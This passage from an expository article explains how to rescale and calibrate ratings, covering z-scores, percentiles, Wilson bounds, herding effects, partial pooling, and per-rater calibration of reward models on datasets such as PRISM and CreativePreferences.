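Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2002) made the best-known comparison of these methods in *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*. They used 100,000 film ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 943 users of the recommendation site MovieLens. They hid ten of each person's ratings and predicted them from the ratings of people with similar tastes, using 404 variants of the algorithm. Some variants used raw ratings, some used deviations from each rater's mean, and some used z-scores. Deviations and z-scores both gave clearly better predictions than raw ratings, but z-scores were not significantly better than deviations.

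A simpler test in the same paper ignored similarity of taste and averaged the ratings of everyone who had seen a film:

| Ratings averaged | Mean absolute error, in stars |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.8354 |
| Z-scores | 0.7900 |
| Deviations from each rater's mean | 0.7835 |

Centering reduced the error by about 6%. Part of that gain must come from adding the user's own mean back to the prediction, which the raw average does not do. Herlocker and colleagues attribute the differences between users to "different perceptions of the world, and different perceptions of the ratings scale". Centering removes both, and they do not claim that it isolates rating habits.

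Nikolakopoulos and colleagues report that a later analysis found larger benefits from z-scores. They consider the method most useful when the scale is continuous or has many steps. A scale from 1 to 5 leaves little room for differences in spread. They also warn that z-scores more often produce predictions outside the scale, because the method divides by one person's standard deviation and multiplies by another's.

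Mansoury and colleagues tested percentiles on four datasets of film and book ratings. They scored each system from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the ten items it recommended. One algorithm, biased matrix factorization, includes user and item biases, so it corrects for shifts even with raw ratings. On a million MovieLens ratings, it scored 0.116 with raw ratings or z-scores, and between 0.151 and 0.156 with percentiles, depending on how ties were handled. On FilmTrust, a much smaller dataset, its score rose from 0.078 with raw ratings to more than 0.3 with percentiles. Another algorithm, based on users with similar tastes, did equally well with all of these inputs.

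The researchers credit the gains to flatter distributions. Most people rate films they expected to like, so ratings pile up at the top of the scale, and percentiles spread them out. Flatter inputs were correlated with better recommendations in all four datasets, but each correlation rests on only five versions of the data. The software also required positive numbers, so the researchers had to add a constant to the z-scores, which makes the comparison with z-scores harder to interpret.

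Percentiles fail for people who give everything the same rating. More than half of the users of one DVD review site did so, and almost 40% gave only 5s. Mansoury and colleagues dealt with this by temporarily adding a few artificial ratings at every level of the scale before computing the percentiles. With two at each level, a user who gave three 3s gets a percentile of 64 for each, and a user who gave three 5s gets 93. This improved many of the results. However, it assumes that a 5 from one person means more than a 3 from another, which is the assumption that percentiles were supposed to avoid.

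### Whether scores add anything to rankings

A more cautious approach is to keep each rater's ranking and discard the numbers. Wang and Shah proved that the numbers still contain usable information even when nothing is known about raters' habits, a case in which many researchers had thought only rankings were safe to use.

Their basic case has two items and two reviewers, and a coin toss decides which reviewer gets which item. Each item has a true value, and each reviewer may use any rule to turn values into scores, as long as that reviewer would always give a better item a higher score. Because each reviewer sees only one item, there are no rankings, and a method that relies on them can only guess which item is better.

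No fixed rule for picking the better of two items, each scored by a different reviewer, is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Suppose the true values lie between 0 and 1, one reviewer reports them unchanged, and the other adds 1. The generous reviewer's item always scores higher, so picking the higher score is right only half the time. A rule that sometimes picks the lower score fails in other cases, such as when both reviewers are accurate.

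Wang and Shah's solution is to pick the higher-scoring item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores:

P(pick the higher-scoring item) = (1 + w(gap)) / 2, where for example w(gap) = gap / (1 + gap)

To see why this works, call the reviewers' rules f and g, and let item 1 be the better one, with value x₁ greater than x₂. Item 1's lead is f(x₁) − g(x₂) under one assignment and g(x₁) − f(x₂) under the other. The two leads add up to

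[f(x₁) − f(x₂)] + [g(x₁) − g(x₂)]

Both brackets are positive because each reviewer scores better items higher. So if one assignment puts the wrong item ahead, the other puts the right item ahead by a larger margin. The rule is more likely to pick the leading item when the margin is larger, so its chance of being right is always above one half.

With true values of 0.8 and 0.3 and the generous reviewer from before, the scores are either 0.8 against 1.3 or 1.8 against 0.3. The rule picks the better item a third of the time when it trails by 0.5 and 80% of the time when it leads by 1.5, for an average of about 57%.

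Wang and Shah extend the result to more reviewers by pairing them and taking a majority vote. They extend it to longer lists by using the rule to order neighboring items when the rankings don't settle their order. For longer lists, they prove that the method beats every method based on rankings alone if all true orders are equally likely beforehand.

The practical gain is small. In a simulation with two items and one biased reviewer, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, so it was right about 55% of the time. When both reviewers were accurate, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while picking the higher score would have made none. In simulated rankings, the advantage shrank as the number of items grew, because the method only swaps neighboring items. The proof also needs conditions that communities rarely meet. It requires items to be assigned at random, but forums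 do not receive their posts that way. It also assumes that an item has the same true value for everyone, so it covers differences in rating habits but not differences in values.

### Rescaling in AI training

Researchers now apply these formulas to human ratings of AI outputs. For *QoNext* (2025), more than 70 people rated a model's answers from 1 to 5 on content, speed and overall impression. The researchers converted each person's ratings to z-scores, rescaled them back to the 1-to-5 range, and averaged them. Each session contained 54 randomized question-and-answer pairs, which makes it more plausible that the raters saw answers of similar average quality.

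*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) uses z-scores later, while a language model is learning from rewards. The standard version of the algorithm generates several answers and compares each one's reward with the rest of that batch. The modified version groups users by preference and compares each reward with the running mean and standard deviation of all past rewards for the same preference. This is meant to stop preferences that are easy to satisfy from dominating training. The rescaling cannot distinguish an easily satisfied group from one that the model serves better, since both have a high average reward.

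Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, use percentiles to prepare data for a reward model. The reward model scores written critiques of AI-edited images, and those scores then help to train another model to write better critiques. Five trained raters scored 113,898 critiques from 1 to 5 on logic, accuracy and usefulness. The team first dropped one rater, who gave high scores to almost everything. It then processed the remaining scores in three steps:

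1. For each rater, find the share of scores below a given score and the share at or below it, and take the midpoint of the two.
2. Average these midpoints over the raters of a critique.
3. Convert the average to the matching point on a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and use that number as the reward model's target.

For example, suppose a strict rater scores 60% of critiques below 4 and 25% exactly 4. This rater's 4 becomes 0.725, halfway between 0.60 and 0.85. If a generous rater scores 20% of critiques below 4 and 40% exactly 4, that rater's 4 becomes 0.40. If both give the same critique a 4, the average is 0.5625 and the target is about 0.16, slightly above the middle of the curve.

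Chen and colleagues chose percentiles over z-scores because the raw scores were not normally distributed. Z-scores don't require a normal distribution, but equal z-scores correspond to equal ranks only if the raters' distributions have the same shape. In a check that held out one rater at a time, percentiles agreed with human judgment only slightly better than raw or z-scored ratings did. The gain may have been small because the same four people rated everything, as suggested by the final count of 1,366,776 scores, which equals four ratings on three criteria for every critique. If so, constant differences in how high or low they rated would cancel in any comparison between critiques, leaving only differences in the spread and shape of their ratings to correct.

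## Correcting for how many people saw and rated an item

Rescaling a community's scores doesn't correct for differences in audience size between its items. Three effects need separate corrections: an item that more people see collects more votes, an item with more votes has a more precisely measured approval rate, and early votes can attract later ones.

### Views, subscribers and visibility

If a site records views, a developer can divide by them:

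votes per view = (upvotes − downvotes) / exposure

In the earlier example, the answer with 2,000 votes from 100,000 readers then scores 0.02 and the one with 500 votes from 1,000 readers scores 0.5, so their order reverses.

The result still depends on how readily people vote. On one news-sharing site, users viewed 101,281 comments more than 10 million times but cast only 308,515 votes, or about three per hundred views, according to UPI (2013). If another site's readers vote twice as often, its items will score twice as high for the same opinions. Using the share of votes that are positive, upvotes / (upvotes + downvotes), corrects for both audience size and voting rate. But it also ignores everyone who saw the item and didn't vote, so both answers above would score 100% if neither had any downvotes.

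Views are also hard to count. Many Reddit users vote from the feed without opening the post, so page views miss part of the audience. A commenter in *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, an online discussion of ranking methods, suggests using screen size and scrolling to work out which items each user read. This would distinguish items that people read but ignored from items that nobody reached.

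Subscriber counts are easier to get than view counts but are a poor substitute for them. Suppose a forum has 500,000 subscribers, and 10% of viewers upvote each of two posts. One post reaches 200,000 people and gets 20,000 votes, while the other reaches 2,000 people and gets 200. Dividing both totals by 500,000 leaves the first post a hundred times ahead. Comparisons between forums are also unreliable, because some forums have many inactive subscribers and some posts reach people who never subscribed.

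Taking logarithms of vote totals turns audience size into an additive shift. If all of a venue's items have the same audience, subtracting the venue's average log score removes that shift, along with the venue's average approval. Logarithms are undefined for totals of zero or below, and adding 1 to every count avoids zeros but distorts small counts. At an approval rate of 2%, raising the audience from 50 to 5,000 raises log2(1 + votes) by 5.7, while the same hundredfold increase raises it by 6.6 when counts are large.

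A developer without view counts can rank each item against others from the same venue and period, because those items had roughly the same potential audience. As with other rankings within a group, the best post of a dull day gets the same rank as the best post of an excellent day.

Ranking within a venue doesn't correct for position on the page. Inverse-propensity weighting does, by counting each vote more heavily if the voter was unlikely to see the item:

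estimated approval rate = (sum over upvotes of 1 / chance that the voter saw the item) / number of visitors

Suppose 1,000 people visit a page. Each has an 80% chance of seeing the top answer, which gets 80 upvotes, and a 5% chance of seeing the bottom answer, which gets 10. Dividing each vote by the chance of seeing the answer makes a vote for the top answer count as 1.25 and a vote for the bottom answer count as 20, so the approval rates are 10% and 20%. If every visitor has the same chance of seeing an item, this is the same as dividing its upvotes by its expected views. The method becomes more useful when the chances differ between visitors, for example because phone users see fewer answers.

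The weights make estimates for rarely seen items unstable. One more vote raises the bottom answer's rate by 2 percentage points, but the top answer's by only about 0.1. The method also fails for items that nobody could see. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, note that Reddit displays only the top 200 comments by default, so readers never see many comments in popular threads. The developer also has to know each item's chance of being seen. One way to measure this is to show some visitors the items in random order. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order gave the least biased ratings, but it also shows readers a lot of uninteresting material.

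### Few votes and many votes

Correcting for exposure doesn't show how reliable the result is. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) first describes the problem with sorting by net votes. An item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes outranks one with 600 and 400, by a net score of 1,000 to 200, even though its approval share is lower (55% versus 60%). Sorting by approval share fixes this, but it gives a perfect score to an item with one upvote and no downvotes.

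Suppose 9 of 10 voters approve of one item and 850 of 1,000 approve of another. The raw shares, 0.90 and 0.85, favor the first. A more cautious method ranks items by the lowest share that is reasonably compatible with the votes. The usual formula is the lower end of the Wilson interval:

lower bound = [p + z²/(2n) − z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The two items get

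(0.900 + 0.192 − 0.267) / 1.384 ≈ 0.60

(0.850 + 0.002 − 0.022) / 1.004 ≈ 0.83

so the second item now ranks higher. The upper ends of the intervals are 0.98 and 0.87. The first item may well be the more popular one, but ten votes are too few to establish it.

Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, returns to the problem with a method he considers more flexible. A Bayesian average adds imaginary votes to the real ones:

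Bayesian average = (C·m + approvals) / (C + n)

C is the number of imaginary votes and m is the share of them that approve, often set to the average approval rate across all items. With C = 10 and m = 0.7, the two items score 0.80 and about 0.85, so the second ranks higher. With m = 0.85, they score 0.875 and 0.85, so the first ranks higher. The order changes when m is about 0.80. Nine approvals out of ten are easier to believe on a site where most items are popular.

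*Ranking Items With Star Ratings* combines both ideas for ratings with several levels. It adds one imaginary rating at each level, then subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the average. With the multiple set to 1.65, an item with ten five-star ratings scores 3.82, while an item with a thousand ratings split evenly between four and five stars scores 4.47.

Lower bounds put small communities at a consistent disadvantage. Suppose community A has 100,000 readers and community B has 1,000. In both, 3% of readers vote on an item and 90% of the votes are positive. An item from A then has 3,000 votes and a Wilson lower bound of 0.889, while an item from B has 30 votes and a bound of 0.744. Even if all 30 of B's voters approved, the bound would be 0.886, still below A's. Collecting more items from B doesn't help, because the formula lowers each of their scores by more than it lowers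 the scores of A's items.

This caution can make sense for a website choosing what to put at the top of a page, where a bad choice wastes many readers' time. It makes less sense for training data from several communities, because the reward model would learn to prefer whatever large communities like. A Bayesian average lowers scores above m and raises those below it, so if m is the average over all communities, it pulls a small community's scores toward the tastes of the others. Using the community's own average avoids this, although that average may need partial pooling if the community has rated few items. Another option is to keep the raw share and give uncertain items less weight in training, but this doesn't settle how much influence each community should have.

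### When early votes attract later ones

The Wilson formula assumes that people vote independently. If they follow earlier voters, a thousand votes contain less information than a thousand independent ones, and the interval is too narrow.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested this with 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site. Over five months, they gave some new comments an artificial upvote or downvote and left the rest alone. According to a press report reprinted by Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 comments received an upvote and 1,942 a downvote. They assigned these votes at random, so differences in comment quality could not explain a difference in later scores.

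MIT News reports that an artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote up and raised final scores by 25% on average. It also made a very high score 30% more likely. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but other users responded with enough upvotes to cancel the effect. Taylor writes that the researchers found little evidence that the artificial votes had merely drawn in different kinds of voters, and that changes of opinion explain at least part of the effect.

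Herding occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of economics, IT, fun or general news. If early votes attract more votes in a politics forum but not in an IT forum, the politics forum's scores may be more spread out even if its members' opinions are not. Dividing by the standard deviation would narrow that spread, but it would not identify which comments had benefited from lucky early votes.

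Glenski and Weninger ran similar experiments on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. They randomly gave 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, they recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes:

| Average change in final score | After an upvote | After a downvote |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 study, comments | +25% | no lasting effect |
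| Reddit, posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Reddit, comments | no significant effect | −37.4% |

The Reddit study therefore confirms that a single early vote can change the outcome, but it does not confirm that readers correct unfair downvotes. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2013 site ordered comments by time, while Reddit orders them by score. An early downvote on Reddit moves a comment down the page, where fewer people see it, so the experiment measures the combined effect of social influence and exposure.

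The averages are also sensitive to a few items with enormous scores. The effects on posts became clearly significant only after Glenski and Weninger removed the top 1% of scores or used methods less sensitive to extremes. With some of those methods, they also found that upvotes had a positive effect on comments, so the lack of such an effect in the table is uncertain.

Herding can create apparent differences in taste between communities whose members started with the same preferences and rating habits. In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts divided listeners into separate groups that saw only their own group's download counts, and different songs became popular in different groups. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reports a similar result with AI-generated images.

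No formula can remove the influence of earlier votes from the final totals, because its size and direction differ from item to item, and randomized votes show only the average effect. It is more effective to collect votes differently, for instance by hiding the score until a person has voted. Glenski and Weninger describe Wu and Huberman's comparison of two platforms. Ratings followed regular patterns on the platform that hid the score this way, while opinions on the one that showed earlier ratings tended to be either neutral or polarized.

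### CreativePreferences

Developers who use existing votes usually have only the totals. The largest recent example is CreativePreferences, the dataset presented in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and humor, and combines votes with decisions by editors and other experts. Only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes. The rest are totals of votes and other engagement, which don't show who influenced whom.

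The researchers turned most of these totals into labels by comparing items from similar settings:

| Signal | Compared with | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of research papers | Papers from the same venue and year | Top quarter against bottom quarter |
| Engagement with news tweets | The same outlet's tweets that day | Above or below the median |
| Votes on shared links | Links in the same Reddit community that day | Top quarter against bottom quarter |
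| Followers of online novels | Novels of the same genre and year | High against low |
| Votes on jokes | Jokes of similar length, format and topic | Top quarter against bottom quarter |

These comparisons require consistent counts. For one conference, the publisher's records showed almost no citations because the citation database had attached them to earlier versions of the papers. The labels were wrong until the team rematched the records. The team also avoided mixing two citation databases within a venue and year, since a paper could otherwise rank higher just because its database counted more citations.

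Ranking items within one community and day still leaves large differences in exposure. For the shared links, Spangher and colleagues trained a model to predict a link's rank from background facts alone, such as the hour of posting, the website linked to and how often the author posted. The model had an AUC of 0.844, meaning it scored a randomly chosen high-ranked link above a randomly chosen low-ranked one about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then grouped links by the model's predictions and kept equal numbers of high- and low-ranked links in each group, which reduced the AUC to 0.508. This also removes some real preferences, because readers may like certain websites for their quality.

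Posting time was a large confound on Stack Exchange's mathematics site. In 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question, the earlier answer had the higher score 67.3% of the time. Among pairs whose scores differed by at least five votes, it did so 76.4% of the time. Keeping only pairs with a clear winner, a common way to reduce noise, can therefore make the timing problem worse. Earlier answers had longer to collect votes, though they may also have come from more knowledgeable people. (Stanford's rule of keeping only pairs in which the later comment won guards against the head start.)

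To correct for this, the team matched high- and low-scoring answers on their position in the thread and the three-year period in which they appeared. It later stopped matching on position and instead matched on how well the question's text alone predicted a high score. The AUC of a model given only the publication year fell from 0.598 in the version matched on position to 0.507 in the final version. The AUC of a simple model given only the answer's words fell much less, from 0.658 to 0.621. The answers' wording therefore still predicted votes after most of the effect of the year was removed.

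The team also tested its methods for finding confounds by creating one. It resampled the jokes so that high-scoring ones tended to come from later years, and the year alone then predicted success with an AUC of 0.75. Comparing only jokes from the same period reduced the AUC to 0.53, and the audit correctly flagged the year as a confound.

Stories from the forum r/WritingPrompts had a fixed cutoff instead, with a score of at least 10 counting as high regardless of the year or the story's place in the thread. A model given only when a story appeared and its place in the thread predicted votes better (AUC 0.829) than the full model trained on the stories' text (AUC 0.792).

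The researchers tested whether a model trained on full texts picks up preferences that written criteria miss. On the stories, its lead over a model based on such criteria fell from 0.097 to 0.037 after they adjusted for timing. When they compared only stories from the same fifth of the posting order, the lead shrank by only about 30%. They call the result mixed. Early stories may score well because more people see them or because more committed authors write them, and the researchers cannot separate these explanations with their data.

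## Estimating a group's habits from little data

Mean-centering, z-scores and user biases all need an estimate of a group's habits, and an estimate based on a few ratings can be badly wrong. If a group's first four scores happen to be high, a developer who treats their average as the group's usual rating will adjust its later scores too far down. Partial pooling reduces this risk by blending a group's own data with the average over groups. It uses a model from meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining results from separate studies.

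### One true value or many

Suppose several communities rate the same answer. Each community's mean score has a sampling variance, V, which measures how much the mean would vary by chance from one sample of ratings to the next. A meta-analysis combines the means into a weighted average:

M = sum of (weight × mean) / sum of weights

*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) compares two models for choosing the weights. The common-effect model assumes that every group has the same true value, so the means differ only by chance, and it gives each group a weight of 1/V. The random-effects model assumes that the true values also differ, with a variance of τ² (tau squared). Training material from Cochrane (2022), a medical review organization, gives the weight as 1/(V + τ²).

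The choice between common-effect and random-effects weights matters most when groups differ in size. If a large forum has V = 0.01 and a small one has V = 1, the common-effect weights are 100 and 1. With τ² = 1, the random-effects weights are 0.99 and 0.5, so the large forum counts only about twice as much. More ratings from the large forum give a better estimate of its own opinion, but they add little information about how groups in general rate the answer.

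Three statistics describe how much k groups differ. Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances from the common-effect average, each divided by its sampling variance:

Q = sum of (mean − M)² / V

If the groups differ only by chance, Q is about k − 1 on average. I² is the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

The 95% prediction interval estimates the range in which a new, similar group's true value would fall:

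M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of M in the random-effects model, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of groups shrinks.

For example, suppose six communities rate one answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Three communities have a mean rating of 8 and three have a mean rating of 4, each with V = 0.25.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | equal weights | 6 |
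| 95% confidence interval, common-effect | 6 ± 1.96 × √(0.25/6) | 5.6 to 6.4 |
| Q | 6 × 2² / 0.25 | 96 (about 5 expected by chance) |
| I² | (96 − 5) / 96 | 95% |
| τ² | variance of the six means − V = 4.8 − 0.25 | 4.55 |
| 95% prediction interval | 6 ± 2.57 × √(4.55 + 0.80) | 0.1 to 11.9 |

No community's mean is near 6, even though the common-effect interval around that average is narrow. Deeks and colleagues warn that such an average may describe an effect that exists in no population. Switching to a random-effects model doesn't solve this, because its average is also 6, but its prediction interval does show that the communities disagree. That interval runs past the end of the scale because there are only six groups and the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, while these communities form two clusters.

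I² estimates the share of the observed variation between forums that isn't due to chance. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* notes that researchers often misread it as the size of the differences. If forums differed by only a tenth of a star but each had a huge number of ratings, I² would be close to 100%, because almost none of that small variation would be due to chance.

A large τ² also doesn't explain why groups differ. In the example, three communities may be more generous, or their members may like the answer more. Deeks and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where it can be very hard to tell whether trial results differ because of the patients or the methods. The random-effects model treats the differences as random because nobody knows their cause. Its average is unbiased only if the biases of individual studies balance out, which Deeks and colleagues consider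 unlikely. Averaging over communities likewise removes the effect of rating habits only if generous and harsh communities offset each other.

Liu and colleagues argue that developers must first decide what to estimate, such as an average preference, one for each subgroup or one for each person. If the six communities really disagree about the answer, a more precise estimate of 6 doesn't help a developer who needs to know what each community wants.

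### How much of a group's own estimate to keep

Partial pooling uses the random-effects model to estimate each group's own value. Let μ be the average shift over all groups, θ one group's true shift, and x the estimate of θ from that group's ratings alone. The pooled estimate is

ω·x + (1 − ω)·μ

where ω (omega) is a weight between 0 and 1. The sampling error in x has variance V, and true shifts vary around μ with variance τ². If the two are independent, the expected squared error is

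ω²·V + (1 − ω)²·τ²

The first term is the cost of trusting noisy data, and the second is the cost of treating the group as average. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives ω·V = (1 − ω)·τ², and therefore

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Suppose τ² = 1, single ratings have a variance of 4, and a group's scores run 2 points above the average for comparable items. After n ratings, V = 4/n:

| Ratings | ω | Shift kept | Expected squared error, own average | Expected squared error, partial pooling |
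|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |

Using μ for every group would give an expected squared error of 1 in every row. Partial pooling has a lower expected error than either alternative, but once a group has 36 ratings, it is hardly better than the group's own average. The formula for ω has the same form as I², which Deeks and colleagues also write as τ² divided by the sum of τ² and a typical sampling variance. An I² of 95% therefore means partial pooling keeps about 95% of a typical group's departure from the average.

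Partial pooling protects only against chance. If the group scored 2 points high because it received better items, the method would remove 1.98 points of real quality with 400 ratings, but only 1 point with four. Partial pooling therefore does less damage than full centering when data are scarce, but this advantage disappears as ratings accumulate.

The calculation also assumes that ratings are independent, but ratings from the same person are not. Suppose that 1 of the variance of 4 comes from differences between the group's members and 3 comes from variation within each member's ratings. If ten members give 40 ratings each, V is 1/10 + 3/400 = 0.1075 instead of 0.01, and the group keeps 1.81 points of its shift instead of 1.98.

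*Who and What?* (2026) reanalyzes POPQUORN, a dataset that links ratings of text to the raters' backgrounds. In a model that allowed for differences between items but not between individual raters, non-binary people gave scores 0.23 points lower than men did, with a standard error of 0.06. Giving each rater a personal shift left the estimate at 0.23 but raised the standard error to 0.21, so the difference was no longer statistically significant. The group difference had looked well established in the first model because a few people had supplied a large number of ratings.

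The number of groups also matters, because τ² is estimated from the differences between them. The multiplier t in the prediction interval is 12.71 for two studies, compared with 1.96 for a very large number. A developer with only communities A and B from the earlier example can calculate τ², but the estimate will be too uncertain to give a reliable ω.

Stretch is harder to estimate than shift because it requires items of clearly different quality. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies partial pooling to AI models that grade text under several rubrics. Five reference examples for one rubric hardly constrain the slope between the AI's grades and human ones, but pooling across rubrics makes the estimate usable. If the slope still appears below about 0.3, the paper recommends fixing the AI's instructions, because its grades on that rubric are almost unrelated to human grades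 and rescaling can't repair that.

### PEBS on the PRISM ratings

PRISM is well suited to testing partial pooling because it identifies which ratings came from the same person. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English-speaking crowdworkers and asked each to hold six conversations with chatbots, including some about personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 language models answered each participant's opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. They received no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

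Kirk and colleagues collected 68,371 scored answers this way. They chose ratings over rankings to capture strength of preference, but acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people. Participants also wrote their own messages, so two raters rarely scored the same answer. A high average could come from generous scoring, easy questions or happening to get better models.

The dataset also shows that the model people prefer on average may not be most people's first choice. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among the answers to an opening message.

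Raj's method, PEBS, stands for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage". "Empirical Bayes" means that the average and spread used for pooling come from the data rather than from a prior assumption. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's choices. Raj used 26,876 pairs of answers from 1,391 participants. The model picked the preferred answer 64% of the time for people it had not seen in training.
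2. For each rater, fit the working equation as a straight line, score = a + b·r + e, with the reward model's score r in place of approval. Raj did this for 1,394 people with at least six ratings.
3. Calculate the sampling variance of each stretch, V = σ² / (n × variance of r), where σ² is the noise variance and n the number of ratings. The stretch is uncertain if someone rated few answers or if the reward model gave all those answers similar scores.
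4. Estimate τ² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the fitted stretches. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
5. Average the stretches over raters, with weights of 1/V.
6. Use ω to blend each rater's stretch with this average, then treat the shifts in the same way.

Raj estimates that raters' shifts have a standard deviation of almost 11 points (a variance of 115.7) and that the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. With these figures, someone with six ratings keeps about 56% of their estimated departure from the average shift, and someone with 144, the most in the data, keeps about 97%.

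To test the method, Raj repeatedly hid a fifth of the ratings and predicted them from the rest. The table shows the typical error in points (root mean square error):

| Calibration | Error | Change from shared line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 | −8.58% |

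The improvement was 8.58% (95% confidence interval: 7.59% to 9.42%). Fitting raters separately produced most of the 2.19-point gain, and partial pooling contributed only 0.4 points. Partial pooling still predicted better than unpooled individual lines for 77.3% of raters.

Adjusting only the shifts reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only the stretches. Adjusting the shifts helped even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores so that they contained no information about the answers. PEBS on PRISM therefore works largely by learning how high each person's scores usually are, much like a cautious form of mean-centering.

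Ratings from a single conversation share a topic and often a model, so random splits make prediction easier. When Raj hid whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.88%. Training on earlier ratings and predicting later ones gave 7.55%. A competing method, P-GenRM, achieved 8.13% on hidden conversations by grouping users into learned types, but it needs extra computation for each prediction.

PEBS did worse than the shared line when raters had about three ratings each, but better from five ratings onwards. Lines fitted separately to each rater needed 20 ratings to match the shared line. Raj attributes the loss at three ratings to the trade-off between bias and variance, but a correctly calculated ω cannot increase the expected error. The estimated variances were probably too unreliable, since three points leave little information after fitting a line with two parameters. Raj recommends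 using the shared line until a rater has given at least five ratings.

The large number of raters made τ² easy to estimate. In a simulation based on PRISM, not knowing the true τ² raised the average squared error of the estimated stretches by about 0.2% with 1,394 raters and by about 4% with 100. The simulation did not go below 100 raters, so it provides little evidence about a developer with only a few communities.

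### Harm ratings, subreddits and other base models

Raj repeated the test on harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). All 100 raters scored the same 150 prompts, so differences between their averages could not come from seeing different items. The instructions gave an example for each end of the scale, with a question about the weather at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100. PEBS still reduced the error by 9.66%, about as much as on PRISM. The examples therefore did not make the raters' scores interchangeable, although the instructions had asked raters to use their own values between the two ends. Oddly, adjusting the shift or the stretch alone increased the error, while adjusting both reduced it.

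The benefit was smaller on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. Grouping the data by author reduced the error by 1.21%, and the reduction was statistically significant in only one of Raj's two tests.

The most relevant test for communities used the 18 subreddits in Stanford's preference dataset. These groups are so large that V is tiny and ω is close to 1, so PEBS reduces to fitting each subreddit separately. Separate fits reduced the error by 8.00%, and partial pooling added nothing. A developer combining a few large forums therefore needs to calibrate each one separately but gains little from pooling, which helps with small communities and individual raters.

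Raj also derived a formula that predicts the gain from a small pilot sample. For shifts, it follows from the expected errors above. Treating everyone as average gives a squared error of τ², and partial pooling reduces it to τ²·(1 − ω), so the gain is τ²·ω. A similar term covers stretch. The formula predicted an improvement of 8.43% on PRISM and exactly 8.00% on the subreddits, where there was nothing for partial pooling to correct. On MultiPref, which records preferences on a five-point scale, it predicted 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes this failure to the method's assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

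Further failures occurred when Raj changed the base model, the language model from which the reward model is built. These tests used HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores answers on five attributes, including coherence and verbosity, but does not identify its raters. Raj treated the attributes as if they were five raters. The table shows the reduction in error for coherence scores, depending on which attribute the reward model had learned to predict:

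| Base model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 42% | 43% |
| Mistral-Small | 20% (may be chance) | 42% |
| Yi-1.5 | −110% | 43% |
| Llama-3 | −171% | 43% |

A figure of −171% means the error almost tripled. The reward models built on Llama-3 and Yi-1.5 gave nearly the same coherence score to every answer, which leaves little basis for fitting a line, though Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause. Five "raters" are also too few to estimate τ² well. These results are a reason to check that a reward model's scores vary before calibrating them, but they don't show that PEBS fails on people. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three base models that Raj tried, including one from the Llama family.

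### Why better calibration leaves rankings unchanged

PEBS does not help predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. The rater's shift cancels when two answers are compared, leaving b·(r₁ − r₂), the stretch times the difference in reward.

As long as b is positive, the answer with the higher reward keeps the higher calibrated score, so pair accuracy, the share of choices predicted correctly, cannot change. In Raj's test, it was 68.34% with either the shared line or PEBS. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative b, but this did not alter the result.

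Calibration can still change how confident a prediction is. In the Bradley-Terry model, a larger stretch b turns the same difference in reward into a more certain choice. Raj reports that the average Bradley-Terry penalty fell by 5.7%, although the typical pair hardly changed. A minority of raters accounted for the gain, and Raj identifies them by their unusual shifts. That explanation is doubtful, because if the same rater scored both answers in a pair, the shift cancels and only the stretch can have changed the penalty.

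Raj also relabeled PRISM's pairs using calibrated rewards and trained new language models on those labels. Accuracy on new users' choices rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But if each pair came from one rater, the uncalibrated rewards would have produced the same labels. The improvement would then come from replacing people's choices with the reward model's predictions rather than from calibration.

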